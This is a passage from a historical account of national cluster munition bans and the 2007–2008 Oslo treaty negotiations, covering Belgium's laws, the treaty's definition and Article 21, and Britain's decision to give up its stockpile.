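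Van der Maelen replied that an army could fire ten small bombs in place of one large one. Even at a failure rate of 1%, the two million submunitions used in Iraq would have left 20,000 duds, and manufacturers measured that rate under ideal conditions. He also said that self-destruct mechanisms needed more sensitive fuzes, which made the remaining duds more dangerous. Six months later, the war in Lebanon supported his point about testing, as self-destructing M85 submunitions were among the duds.

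Two other members doubted that a Belgian ban would help civilians. Stef Goris argued that it would remove one of the most reliable products from the market and leave armies to buy cheaper Russian and Chinese weapons. This argument was weak for the contract in question, since the German army was unlikely to buy from either country. Philippe Monfils, the committee's chairman, thought that probably nobody would follow Belgium. He said that no country had copied Belgium's law on universal jurisdiction, and that parliament later had to narrow that law considerably.

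In *Amendements* (2005), Monfils, Bacquelaine and Denis had already proposed exempting submunitions with self-destruct or self-neutralising devices from the ban. The committee rejected an amendment close to the industry's wording by 11 votes to 5, and approved the bill by the same margin. The Chamber then adopted the Senate's text unchanged, by a "sound majority" according to JURIST's *Belgium first country to ban cluster bombs* (2006).

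### The definition and its exceptions

The new law defined a submunition as any munition that separates from a parent munition to perform its function, with no threshold for number, weight or failure rate. Read literally, the definition also covered smoke and illuminating rounds. The committee agreed that it did not mean to ban these, but a court might have read the text differently.

Four members, Goris and Van der Maelen among them, therefore signed a second bill on the day of the vote. Giet, Bacquelaine and colleagues (2006), in *précisant la loi complétant la loi du 3 janvier 1933*, proposed two exceptions:

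- Dispensers that contain only smoke, illuminating material or electronic countermeasures.
- Devices with several munitions that serve only to pierce and destroy armoured vehicles. The user must be able to control where they go, so that they cannot saturate an area, and they must never explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact.

The day after the vote, Expatica's *Belgian news in brief, 17 February 2006* (2006) reported that the governing coalition was ready to weaken the ban to protect jobs at Forges de Zeebrugge and, above all, to avoid a row with the United States. Goris called the second bill only a clarification, but he also told the committee that it would reassure the port of Antwerp, which feared a ban on transit, and a Walloon firm that made advanced submunitions, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2006).

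The second exception was stricter than the industry's proposal in that a low failure rate was not enough to qualify. Robert Denis, who wanted the army to be free to use anti-tank submunitions, complained that the conditions contradicted each other, since anything that can pierce a tank can also kill a soldier. Parliament passed the bill in March. Belgium reported in 2011 that it had no production facilities for cluster munitions, so the exception does not seem to have created a Belgian industry in weapons that the later treaty bans.

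Both laws took effect on 9 June 2006 and gave Belgium three years to destroy its stocks. The army had 115,210 artillery shells containing 10.1 million submunitions, according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. In May 2007 Belgium told other governments that it would finish early. In December 2009, six months after the deadline, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2009), an alliance of campaign groups, pointed out that Belgium had announced only that it had finished transporting the shells. The shells took much longer to destroy than the army's mines had, and a contractor in Italy destroyed the last shells in August 2010.

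### The ban on investment

Belgium was also the first country to make it a crime to invest in companies that produce cluster munitions. In December 2006 Mahoux proposed adding these weapons to a law against financing anti-personnel mines, and parliament agreed in March 2007. Belgian banks could no longer own shares in the producers or lend to them, as JURIST (2007) reported, and parliament planned to publish a list of the companies. Two large banks, KBC and Fortis, had already withdrawn their investments. Research by the campaign group Netwerk Vlaanderen had prompted some financial institutions to change their policies before the law required them to.

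Unlike a ban on production, a ban on investment also affects producers in countries that never give up the weapon. One small country's law probably had little direct effect, since a large arms company can borrow elsewhere, but the effect would grow if many countries passed similar laws. By 2018, 35 states had said that the Convention on Cluster Munitions' ban on assistance covers investment, according to Stop Explosive Investments (2018).

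### Norway, Austria and the moratoria

Norway had decided in 2003 not to use cluster munitions in Afghanistan. In May 2006 its defence ministry suspended all use until it had further tested the weapons' failure rates. (Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action give the May date, but a French National Assembly document dates the moratorium to June.) In November Norway extended the moratorium until states had concluded a binding treaty, so its end no longer depended on the tests.

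Austria announced a moratorium on the use of cluster munitions in February 2007, at the Oslo conference that opened the treaty talks. Its parliament passed a permanent ban that December, when Vienna hosted a later round. The law prohibits development, production, trade, transit, use and possession, and gave the army three years to destroy its stocks.

Austria's army had 12,672 artillery shells, bought in 1998 and 1999 for €10.44 million. Each held 49 or 63 submunitions, for a total of between 620,000 and 800,000, and every submunition had a backup self-destruct fuze. Austria therefore gave up fairly new weapons of a kind that other governments wanted to exempt. In the treaty talks, its delegates argued that producers' claimed failure rates did not match results in the field. After the law took effect, Austria still took part in UN missions but asked its partners not to use cluster munitions.

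The table lists the main measures in order of date.

| State | Date | Legal form | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | February and March 2006 | Two statutes | Total ban, with exceptions for smoke, illumination, countermeasures and some anti-armour weapons |
| Norway | May or June 2006, extended in November | Government moratorium | Use, at first until further tests, then until a treaty |
| Germany | 2006 | Defence ministry plan | Partial and phased, with a 1% limit on failures |
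| Austria | February 2007 | Government moratorium | Use |
| Hungary | May 2007 | Announcement of a moratorium | Use, until a treaty |
| Netherlands | June 2007 | Government suspension | Use, until further notice |
| Austria | December 2007 | Statute | Total ban |
| Croatia | December 2007 | Government moratorium | Use, production and transfer |
| United States | December 2007 | Provision in a spending act | Export of munitions with a failure rate above 1% |
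| Bosnia and Herzegovina | February 2008 | Government moratorium | Use, until a treaty |
| Bulgaria | February 2008 | Government moratorium | Use, until a treaty entered into force |
| Spain | June 2008 | Government moratorium | Use, production and transfer |
| United States | June 2008 | Executive policy | Use of munitions above 1%, restricted until 2018 and then ended |
| Ireland | December 2008 | Statute to carry out the convention | Total ban |

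### Partial bans

Germany planned to give up cluster munitions in stages. It would first stop using those with a failure rate above 1%, keep the more reliable ones for a transitional period, and eventually replace them with other weapons. The contract with Forges de Zeebrugge applied the same standard. Lacroix told the Belgian committee that Germany would start production only once it had assurances of 99% reliability, as its new rules on submunitions required.

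One likely replacement was the SMArt-155, a German artillery shell with two submunitions that each search for a single target. The treaty's definition of cluster munitions later excluded such weapons, so Germany could sign a total ban in 2008 and still keep the kind of weapon it had planned to use instead.

There was a reasonable argument for limiting the failure rate of submunitions. Israel fired more than four million into southern Lebanon, according to Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action, and the highest UN estimate of the duds was one million. A 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000, or 96% fewer. But governments would have to rely on failure rates measured on a test range, and soft ground or old fuzes can make the real rate much higher. A lower failure rate also does nothing to protect people in the target area during the attack.

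Both houses of the Swiss parliament voted to prohibit cluster munitions that were dangerous because they were "unreliable" or inaccurate, but Swissinfo's *Partial ban on cluster bombs draws fire* reported that Switzerland could keep its arsenal largely intact. France rejected a complete ban in January 2007, telling a deputy in a reply published by the National Assembly that its armies still could not do without the weapons. French forces had not used any since 1991. France nevertheless signed the Oslo treaty less than two years after rejecting the ban.

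### States that later stayed out

In December 2007 the US Congress barred exports of cluster munitions unless at least 99% of their submunitions work as intended. The buyer must also agree to use the weapons only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present. Congress put the rule in the same annual spending act that extended the landmine export moratorium, so it had to keep renewing the rule, which it did.

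According to Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action, nearly all American cluster munitions had a failure rate above 1%, so the rule stopped exports of almost the entire stockpile. American forces could still use those weapons, and companies could sell newer ones that met the standard. The 1992 landmine moratorium had made no such distinction. For cluster munitions, Congress adopted roughly the approach the Pentagon had unsuccessfully promoted for mines in 1995.

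In June 2008, a month after negotiators in Dublin agreed on the treaty, the US government applied the 1% limit to its own forces. Until 2018, they would need approval from a combatant commander, a very senior officer, to use munitions above the limit, and after that they would stop using those munitions. Poland and Romania, which did not sign the treaty either, limited where they would use cluster munitions. Romania allowed their use only on its own territory, while a Polish defence official said Poland would use them only for defence and did not intend to use them abroad.

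### Whether the national steps came first

Only the earliest measures can have helped to bring about the treaty talks. Belgium's laws, Norway's first moratorium and Germany's plan all came before Norway's invitation of November 2006. Austria and Hungary announced their moratoria at the treaty conferences. Norway's extended moratorium and those of Hungary, Bosnia and Bulgaria were interim measures, meant to last until there was a treaty. Spain acted only after the Dublin conference had agreed on the text.

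The gap between national measures and the start of the treaty process was longer for landmines than for cluster munitions. The American export moratorium came four years before Canada's invitation of October 1996, and Belgium's mine law came 19 months before it. Belgium's first cluster munition law came nine months before Norway's invitation. The time from the first national measure to the signing of a treaty was just over five years for landmines and less than three for cluster munitions.

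The main reason is probably that governments and campaigners had already done this with landmines. In the early 1990s nobody had planned a treaty outside the established forums, and a national measure was one of the few things a willing government could do. By 2006 the Ottawa process offered a model. Van der Maelen told the committee that Belgium should first ban production and then work for a treaty, as it had done with mines. The Lebanon war, which came between the Belgian vote and the Norwegian invitation, also added urgency.

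Belgium's law did not immediately change its diplomacy. At the CCW review conference in November 2006, Belgium joined 24 other states in calling for an agreement against cluster munitions that were unreliable or inaccurate, a weaker rule than the one already in force in Belgium. It also did not join the core group that organised the treaty talks. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action attribute this early caution to reluctance in the government and the armed forces.

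Belgium's example had little direct effect on other parliaments at first. According to AgenSIR's *Belgium*, an identical Italian bill introduced in late 2004 was never debated. Austria, the second country to pass a ban, did so only once the treaty talks were under way. Monfils had expected other countries not to follow Belgium, and he was largely right until Norway opened the talks.

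## The Oslo cluster munition negotiations of 2007 and 2008

Before the CCW's review conference in November 2006, six of its members proposed negotiating a binding agreement on cluster munitions. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted a ban in Dublin, outside the CCW. Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009) gives a detailed account of the talks. Borrie attended many of the meetings as a UN researcher, but he was not a neutral observer. Norway funded the book, and he had urged governments to be ready to leave the CCW.

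### The review conference and Norway's invitation

Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden sponsored the proposal but did not expect consensus on it. Norway did not sponsor it because it did not want to be tied to a CCW process.

Britain argued that existing law was adequate if armies obeyed it. In the final week its delegation worked out a text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The text provided for one more expert meeting, to "consider further" how existing law applied to weapons such as cluster munitions. The conference adopted it, and Mexico formally dissociated itself from the outcome.

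At a meeting in London that March, Borrie had told diplomats that a mandate only to discuss the weapons would be worse than no mandate, because talks could drag on for years and anyone who started negotiations elsewhere would be accused of undermining them. When Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a conference in Oslo, the head of the American delegation immediately called the move "not healthy for the CCW". The British, who had put their compromise together in less than five days, were also annoyed. But their compromise did not commit anyone to negotiate, so Norway had little to undermine.

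### From Oslo to Dublin

Norway hoped that about 30 governments would come to Oslo in February 2007, and 49 did. It particularly wanted Britain there, because other NATO members would then find it harder to call the initiative anti-NATO. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, all major holders of cluster munitions, stayed away from the whole process.

The Oslo Declaration committed its supporters to conclude a treaty by 2008 that would prohibit "cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Norway's diplomats deliberately left the phrase ambiguous. Mexico, which wanted a total ban, could take it to mean all cluster munitions, while Germany could take it to mean only the unreliable ones. Forty-six states endorsed the declaration, but Japan, Poland and Romania did not.

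| Meeting | Date | States |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | February 2007 | 49 attended, 46 endorsed the declaration |
| Lima | May 2007 | 68 attended |
| Vienna | December 2007 | 138 registered |
| Wellington | February 2008 | 124 attended; 119 had endorsed its declaration by late May |
| Dublin | May 2008 | 107 took part fully, 20 observed |

Most of the governments in Oslo came from developed countries. From Lima onwards, many came from Latin America, Africa and Asia, including countries where unexploded submunitions were still injuring people. Borrie (2008) points out in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* that these governments generally cared more about the weapons' effects than about their military usefulness.

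The core group consisted of Norway, Peru and, except for Sweden, the six states that had sponsored the CCW proposal. Its members wrote each draft themselves and added suggestions they thought had broad support. CCW delegates used the more traditional method of putting disputed wording in square brackets. In January 2008 their one-page working definition of a cluster munition had 40 sets of brackets and more than 50 possible versions.

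For the Vienna conference, the core group removed the words about unacceptable harm from the draft definition. The draft now covered cluster munitions in general and left spaces for exceptions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to justify an exception for it. Justifying one became harder for owners of the M85, a self-destructing submunition that had left duds in Lebanon. A Norwegian defence laboratory, the charity Norwegian People's Aid and the British bomb disposal expert Colin King presented test results and field surveys showing that the self-destruct mechanism did not make the weapon acceptable.

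Two camps had formed by the Wellington meeting. The "like-minded" states, mostly American allies, wanted exceptions for certain weapons, a transition period and protection for joint military operations. This group included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Australia and Canada. The "teetotallers", mainly developing countries but also Austria and Mexico, wanted no exceptions. New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, who chaired the meeting, refused to let the like-minded states rewrite the draft there. He attached their proposals as a separate compendium, and the draft went to Dublin as the basis for negotiation.

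Only states that had endorsed the Wellington Declaration could take part fully in Dublin, while others could observe, under the rules in the *Final Document* (2008) of the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions. Norway had used a similar rule for the 1997 landmine talks, but the declaration used then, the Brussels Declaration, committed its supporters to a comprehensive ban. The Wellington Declaration kept the phrase about unacceptable harm, so a government could endorse it and still argue in Dublin for keeping some of its weapons.

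The rules of the Dublin conference called for general agreement but allowed a two-thirds vote if that failed. With all 107 states voting, 36 could have blocked a decision. No proposal from the like-minded states named more than eleven sponsors, so they were probably far short of a blocking minority. Their main leverage was that they could refuse to join the treaty, and the other delegations wanted them in it.

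### The definition

MacKay also led the talks on the definition in Dublin. He held them in open meetings and asked the supporters of each exception what harm the weapon might do to civilians. Campaigners, the ICRC and King could answer the supporters immediately. Several governments wanted to exempt any submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, and others wanted to exempt weapons fired directly at a visible target, but the negotiators adopted neither exception.

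The final text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. A weapon that fits this description is still allowed if it passes all five of these tests:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
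- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out.

The first three tests limit the area the weapon can affect, and the last two limit the danger from duds. The definition sets no maximum failure rate, so governments cannot use test-range results to justify a weapon.

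| Weapon | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (German) and BONUS (French-Swedish) artillery shells | Allowed | Two heavy submunitions that search for targets, with both electronic safeguards |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon (American bomb) | Banned | Detects targets, but has too many submunitions and they are too light |
| M85 submunition | Banned | Self-destructs, but cannot detect a target |
| M73 submunition (British helicopter rockets) | Banned | Only nine to a rocket, but light and unable to detect a target |
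| MAT-120 (Spanish mortar bomb) | Banned | Has electronic safeguards, but its submunitions are light and cannot detect a target |
| APACHE (French missile for attacking runways) | Not covered | Its submunitions weigh more than 20 kilograms |

The weight limits came from a Norwegian proposal that the conference took up in its second week. The upper limit satisfied a French demand, because without it the treaty would have banned the APACHE. The definition also excludes munitions that release only smoke, flares, chaff or electronic effects, and those made solely for air defence. The convention does not cover mines either, even when an aircraft scatters them from a canister.

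The Irish delegation noticed that the ban might not cover bomblets released from dispensers fixed to aircraft, because such a dispenser might not count as a munition. American bombers had carried bomblets this way during the Vietnam War, and one B-52 could drop more than 77,000 in a single run. The negotiators therefore extended the ban to include bomblets released from these dispensers.

Supporters of a total ban objected to any exception, and many campaigners were angry with their own negotiators for accepting one. The campaigners' slogan in Dublin was "NO exceptions, NO delays and NO loopholes". The negotiators replied that the five tests would ban almost all the submunition weapons owned by participating states, and that refusing to discuss exceptions would have left the drafting to the like-minded states. They were largely right about what the tests would ban. However, armies had hardly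 used the permitted shells in combat, so the conference had to judge them mainly by their design.

States seeking a total ban defeated a proposed transition period. Germany, Slovakia and Switzerland had proposed letting members use banned weapons for some years after joining the treaty. Nearly 60 delegations spoke against the idea in one session, and it never regained support.

### Joint operations and Article 21

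Members of the convention may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. The Mine Ban Treaty has a very similar rule, but the United States' allies thought the rule would cause them more trouble with cluster munitions because their troops relied on American aircraft and artillery for support in battle. If a soldier under attack called for an air strike and the American pilot dropped cluster bombs, the soldier might have committed a crime under the law of their own country. Staff officers who helped plan joint operations could face the same risk.

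The United States pressed this point on its allies in private and warned in public that the treaty would damage NATO. Stephen Mull, a State Department official, told reporters that American warships carrying cluster munitions would be unable to join treaty members in disaster relief. This was a great exaggeration, and Borrie reports that it puzzled even officials from NATO countries. The concern about air strikes was more reasonable, though Norway, itself a NATO member, thought joint operations posed no special problem.

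A Swiss diplomat, Christine Schraner Burgener, led talks on the subject, mostly in a small group. The result was Article 21, which has four parts:

1. Members must encourage other states to join.
2. They must tell non-members that they fight alongside about their obligations, and must make their "best efforts" to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions.
3. "Notwithstanding" the general ban, they may take part in military operations with non-members that might use the weapons.
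4. They still may not develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions themselves. Nor may they "expressly request" their use when the choice of munitions is within their "exclusive control".

Britain also wanted explicit permission to host non-members that engaged in prohibited activities, because the United States probably kept cluster munitions at bases on British territory. Many delegations saw this as a way around the ban. The conference president, Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, left it out of the text, so the convention does not state whether a member may host another country's stockpile. Britain accepted the text and announced the next day that it would support a ban covering all its own cluster munitions.

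The Cluster Munition Coalition called Article 21 "the only stain on the fine fabric of the treaty text". Critics see a loophole in the article's last two paragraphs. The third overrides the general ban, and the fourth omits assistance from the list of acts that remain forbidden. A government could therefore claim that its forces may refuel an aircraft carrying cluster bombs or help choose its targets. The words "exclusive control" also seem to let an officer request cluster munitions if an ally shares the decision.

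Supporters of the article replied that several allies would not have joined without it, and that a member's own forces still could not use the weapons. They could also point to the duty to discourage non-members from using them, which the Mine Ban Treaty lacks. But the critics have a strong case on assistance. Norway proposed wording to clarify that the article did not change members' obligations under humanitarian law, but the like-minded did not take it up. On the last day of negotiations, the coalition asked for a more explicit ban on assistance, and Canada refused to reopen the text.

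The article also reduced the treaty's influence over non-members somewhat. If the treaty had barred allies from joining operations in which the United States might use cluster munitions, the United States would have had a practical reason not to bring them. The article instead requires allies to discourage their use, which puts much less pressure on the United States.

### Agreement and entry into force

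On 28 May O'Ceallaigh presented the whole text as a package and asked delegations not to change it. He made one exception, because Lebanon would not agree unless the convention "strongly" encouraged past users of cluster munitions to help clear them. Britain had opposed the word, but London accepted it within two minutes, and O'Ceallaigh added it as a "correction". The conference agreed on the text that evening and formally adopted it on 30 May.

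Members have eight years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their land, and they can ask for extensions of both deadlines. The rules on reservations and withdrawal are the same as in the Mine Ban Treaty. Lithuania later withdrew from the cluster munition convention.

Ninety-four states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, signed the convention in Oslo on 3 and 4 December 2008. It needed 30 ratifications to come into force, which it did on 1 August 2010.

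### The rival protocol

The Oslo process also prompted the CCW's members to act. In June 2007, four months after the Oslo Declaration, the United States announced that it now supported negotiations in the CCW, though not a ban. That November the members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" that would balance military and humanitarian considerations. Russia said it doubted the time was right. The like-minded states supported these talks because they kept the major powers involved and offered an alternative if the Oslo treaty proved too strict.

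The talks missed their original target of 2008 and continued until the CCW's next review conference, in November 2011. The draft protocol considered there would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Members could have kept newer ones that had either a single safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, or a failure rate of no more than 1%, and could have delayed giving up other newer ones for up to 12 years. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel supported a protocol of this kind.

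They argued mainly that the convention did not bind the states with most of the weapons. American officials estimated that non-members held 85 to 90% of the world's stocks. A protocol would have put legal limits on some of those states for the first time and required them to give up large numbers of old weapons. Members of the convention would have remained bound by its stricter rules.

About 50 states rejected the draft, and the ICRC and the Cluster Munition Coalition opposed it. They argued that governments had never banned a weapon and then adopted a weaker agreement that permitted it, and that a protocol would make the newer weapons look legitimate. The M85 would have met the draft's requirement for a single safeguard despite its record in Lebanon. Weapons made before 1980 were already more than 30 years old, so armies would probably have retired many of them anyway.

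The conference ended without a protocol. The consensus rule, which had protected the major powers from a ban in 2006, let supporters of the ban block them in 2011. As a result, the largest holders of cluster munitions accepted no new limits. Whether blocking them was worthwhile depends on how much the convention restrains states that never joined it.

### Differences from the landmine talks

In 1997 the United States openly asked for exceptions at the final landmine negotiations but did not get them. It stayed away from the cluster munition talks and worked through its allies, who won Article 21. It had less influence over the definition of a cluster munition, which banned one of its most advanced weapons.

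The allies also had more to lose in 2008, because several like-minded states still had cluster munitions in service. Many of the governments that negotiated the landmine ban had already given up their mines or had little use for them. This difference helps to explain why the landmine treaty bans a whole class of weapon in one sentence, while the later convention uses five technical tests.

Campaigners relied less on mass mobilisation than they had in the landmine campaign. They had no figure as famous as Diana, Princess of Wales, and worked mainly through the press, parliaments and a small team of technical experts. Survivors still played a prominent part. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost his hands and feet to an American submunition, spoke in Oslo and at the opening in Dublin.

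The legal scholar Corsi presents the Oslo process as a model for negotiating outside consensus forums and parallel to them. The landmine ban had faced no real parallel negotiation in 1997, because the Conference on Disarmament never took up landmines. The cluster munition ban competed with active talks in the CCW, and it gained support more slowly than the landmine ban had. It had 94 signatures at its opening ceremony, compared with 122 for the Mine Ban Treaty, and took 20 months rather than 15 to come into force, although it needed ten fewer ratifications.

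## Britain's 2008 decision to give up all its cluster munitions

Britain tried to keep two types of cluster munition until the last days of the Dublin conference, but gave up both on 28 May 2008. One was an artillery shell that scattered M85 submunitions, and the other was the CRV7, a helicopter rocket that carried smaller M73 submunitions. Britain had made and exported cluster bombs, had used them in two recent wars, and was a close military ally of the United States.

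### The stock and its use

The British company Hunting Engineering made the Royal Air Force's cluster bombs, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament. A campaigner told the Sunday Herald that Britain had exported one model, the BL755, to India and Pakistan, and that Serb forces had also obtained it during the Balkan wars (*The great British bomb scandal*, 2008).

British aircraft dropped cluster bombs over Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003. By late May 2003, British forces had used about 66 of these bombs and about 2,000 artillery shells in Iraq, according to Hansard's *Cluster munitions*. A later official count was 2,098 shells, which contained 102,802 M85 submunitions and were mostly fired around Basra.

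Ministers defended this use. In March 2003 the armed forces minister, Adam Ingram, told Parliament that cluster bombs had a role "that cannot be effectively performed by other means" (Hansard, 2003). The defence ministry also told the campaign group Landmine Action that it considered the danger from duds when deciding whether an attack was proportionate (Moyes, *UXO and proportionality assessments*, 2007). But in July 2003 Ingram admitted that the ministry had never reviewed civilian casualties from duds in the Gulf, Kosovo or Afghanistan (Article 36, *Out of Balance*, 2011).

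### The withdrawal of 2007

The government at first planned to retire its older weapons slowly. In December 2006 the Ministry of Defence said it would withdraw "dumb" cluster munitions, those with neither a self-destruct mechanism nor a way of finding targets, by the mid-2010s. Earlier that year Hilary Benn, the international development secretary, argued in a leaked memo that Britain should stop using cluster munitions, but both the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office disowned the memo.

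On 20 March 2007, a month after Britain endorsed the Oslo Declaration, Defence Secretary Des Browne immediately withdrew the country's "dumb" cluster munitions. DefenceTalk reported that they contained 28 million submunitions and that the ministry called Britain the first major power to stop using such weapons. *UK withdraws cluster munitions* (Hewson, 2007) reports that the RBL755, an improved BL755, accounted for only 536,550 of the submunitions. Nearly all the rest were in M26 artillery rockets.

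| Weapon | Submunitions in each | Stock | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBL755 aircraft bomb | 147 | 3,650 | March 2007 |
| M26 artillery rocket | 644 | about 43,000, implied by the total | March 2007 |
| Artillery shell with M85s | 49 | 56,000 | May 2008 |
| CRV7 helicopter rocket with M73s | 9 | 4,270 | May 2008 |

The 2007 decision thus removed about 90% of Britain's submunitions. The air force was less affected than this figure might indicate, because the RBL755 was already due to retire before 2010, according to Hansard (2004). FlightGlobal's *UK to retire air-launched cluster bomb stockpile* noted that the air force was also about to receive Brimstone, a guided anti-tank missile. Browne kept the types he considered "smart" to balance troops' needs against the protection of civilians, according to JURIST's *UK military to stop using ‘dumb’ cluster bombs* (2007).

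### The dispute over the CRV7

The CRV7 did not fit the government's description of a smart weapon, because the M73 had no self-destruct mechanism. The ministry included the rocket in a list of its cluster munitions in November 2006, but told Parliament in July 2007 that it was not one. Amnesty International UK's *Agencies accuse UK government of reclassifying cluster bomb in order to beat* gives both dates and reports that several campaign groups accused the government of reclassifying the weapon to save it from the coming ban.

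The ministry gave two reasons, according to a BBC report preserved on News Sniffer as *Britain accused over cluster bomb*: the pilot aimed the rocket directly at a target, and each rocket held too few submunitions. Britain wanted the treaty to define a cluster munition as one with at least ten submunitions, and the CRV7 had nine.

Direct aim reduces the risk of hitting the wrong place, but helicopters fire such rockets in salvoes, so the number of submunitions in one rocket is a poor measure of the area affected. A pod of 19 rockets held 171 submunitions, and an Apache with four pods could release 684. American forces had used M73s in Iraq in 2003, and Human Rights Watch found duds there.

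The ministry also said that the ICRC shared its view. Peter Herby, who headed the ICRC's work on mines and other arms, replied that Britain had never discussed the matter with the organisation.

### The M85 study

The government's case for the M85 was stronger because many experts considered it the most reliable submunition of its kind. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) tested that reputation in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the weapon in 2006. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study, Norwegian People's Aid published it, and the researchers presented it at the Vienna conference in December 2007.

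Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers worked out the number of submunitions from debris. Each shell held 49 M85s and left behind an empty casing and a part from its base. By counting these at a strike site, the team could estimate how many submunitions had fallen there, and then compare that with the duds that clearance teams and the Lebanese army had found. The researchers confirmed 19 M85 sites, studied six in detail and had enough evidence at three to calculate a failure rate:

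| Site | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These figures leave out shells that failed to open properly. Including the three at the third site would raise the rate there to 25%.

The sample was small and skewed towards failure, because clearance teams recorded only strikes that had left duds. If the true rate were 1%, about 60% of shells would leave no duds and so never enter the records. This bias could have inflated the average, but it cannot reconcile the findings with the 1% claim. At that rate, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings, assuming that the submunitions failed independently. At another site, the demining charity Mines Advisory Group estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3%, though it had not fully searched the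 area and expected to find more duds.

The self-destruct mechanism helped less than its supporters assumed because it relied on the same arming process and detonator as the impact mechanism. The M85 arms itself as it falls, using the shell's spin and the drag of a ribbon, and arming also lights a delay fuse. If the submunition does not explode on landing, the fuse should set off the detonator seconds later. Damage that stops the arming therefore disables both mechanisms. About half of the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both mechanisms had failed in them.

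Firing trials hid this weakness. In 2006 Norway tested 9,408 M85s on hard gravel and recorded 104 duds, or 1.1%. Nearly all the others exploded on landing, so the self-destruct mechanism came into play only 35 times, and it failed nine times. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.4%. On soft ground, many more submunitions would have depended on the mechanism.

British figures had the same problem. In April 2003 the government told Parliament that the shell had a "proven maximum" failure rate of 2% (Hansard, 2003), while commanders in Iraq were assuming 0.74%. A British trial in 2005 found a rate of 2.3%. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who served under British command near Basra remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4 to 8%. If his recollection was right, British guns left between 4,000 and 8,000 duds in southern Iraq, compared with about 760 at the rate the commanders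 had assumed.

The manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, did not reply when the researchers asked about a nearly identical submunition without the self-destruct mechanism. The British defence ministry was still defending the M85 around 1 May 2008, five months after the Vienna conference. It cited the self-destruct mechanism and said that the weapon had helped to save British lives in Iraq, according to DefenceTalk's *Use of Cluster Bombs* (2008). Members of Parliament opposed the British exemption in a motion recorded by the UK Parliament (2007), citing a failure rate of close to 10%.

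### The decision of May 2008

The ministry's main argument was military. It told the Sunday Herald in April that a ban on all submunitions would "impose serious capability gaps on our armed forces" and remove a means of protecting troops. It added that not every type caused problems after a war. Lord Ramsbotham, a retired general, asked why British forces had never used the M73 if it was so valuable. He suspected that officials simply disliked "losing something from the locker".

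On 19 May, the day the Dublin conference opened, The Times published a letter from retired generals urging Britain to give up its remaining cluster munitions. Weir's *Stop using cluster bombs say top brass* describes what appears to be the same letter and names Sir Michael Rose, who had commanded UN forces in Bosnia, among the signatories. The generals argued that giving up the weapons would strengthen Britain's ability to use force effectively, because cluster munitions consistently killed civilians and damaged the country's standing. Their argument was harder for the ministry to dismiss than a humanitarian appeal because it came from former commanders and concerned military effectiveness.

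Two days later, Prime Minister Gordon Brown's office said he had told British negotiators to "work intensively" for a ban on cluster munitions that caused unacceptable harm. He had also asked the defence ministry to assess the risk the M85 and M73 posed to civilians, according to Dawn's *UK to phase out use of cluster bombs*. The wording left room to keep either weapon if the ministry judged it safe.

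By then the Foreign Office and the Department for International Development opposed the defence ministry's position. On 27 May a senior Foreign Office source told the Guardian that Brown was "very much behind this process" and wanted Britain to sign. The Irish Times' *UK may scrap cluster bomb arsenal*, a reprint of the Guardian story, reports that Britain would give up the M85 at once but still wanted time to phase out the M73.

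Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced the next day that Britain would withdraw all its cluster munitions from service, and the government dropped its request for a phase-out period. *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* (Colin Brown, 2008) reports that the prime minister overruled the objections of defence chiefs. On 9 June, Cooke, a Foreign Office official, confirmed to Parliament that the withdrawal had taken place (*Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*, 2008).

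### The effect in Dublin

Gordon Brown overstated the decision's importance when he said, according to Dawn's *UK to scrap all cluster bombs says Brown*, that it would help to "break the log jam" in the talks. According to Borrie, the Irish hosts already knew they would get a convention with or without Britain. The draft already banned the M73, and France and Germany had largely settled their own difficulties by the end of the first week.

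The announcement made the agreement broader and more secure. The hosts had feared that if Britain stayed out, other American allies with stockpiles would find it harder to join. Zambia praised Brown's decision when it endorsed the text on behalf of the African states, many of which had wanted no exceptions. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom* also credits the change with winning support from other countries, though it does not name them.

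### The law, the stocks and the American bases

Parliament passed the Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act, which took effect on 25 March 2010 and made breaches of the convention a crime. Britain ratified the convention that May. A minister told the House of Lords that the Act gives British personnel a defence if they take part in joint operations with countries outside the convention (Westminster Brief, *Cluster Munitions Convention*, 2025). A later government review found no outstanding legal problems with the Act.

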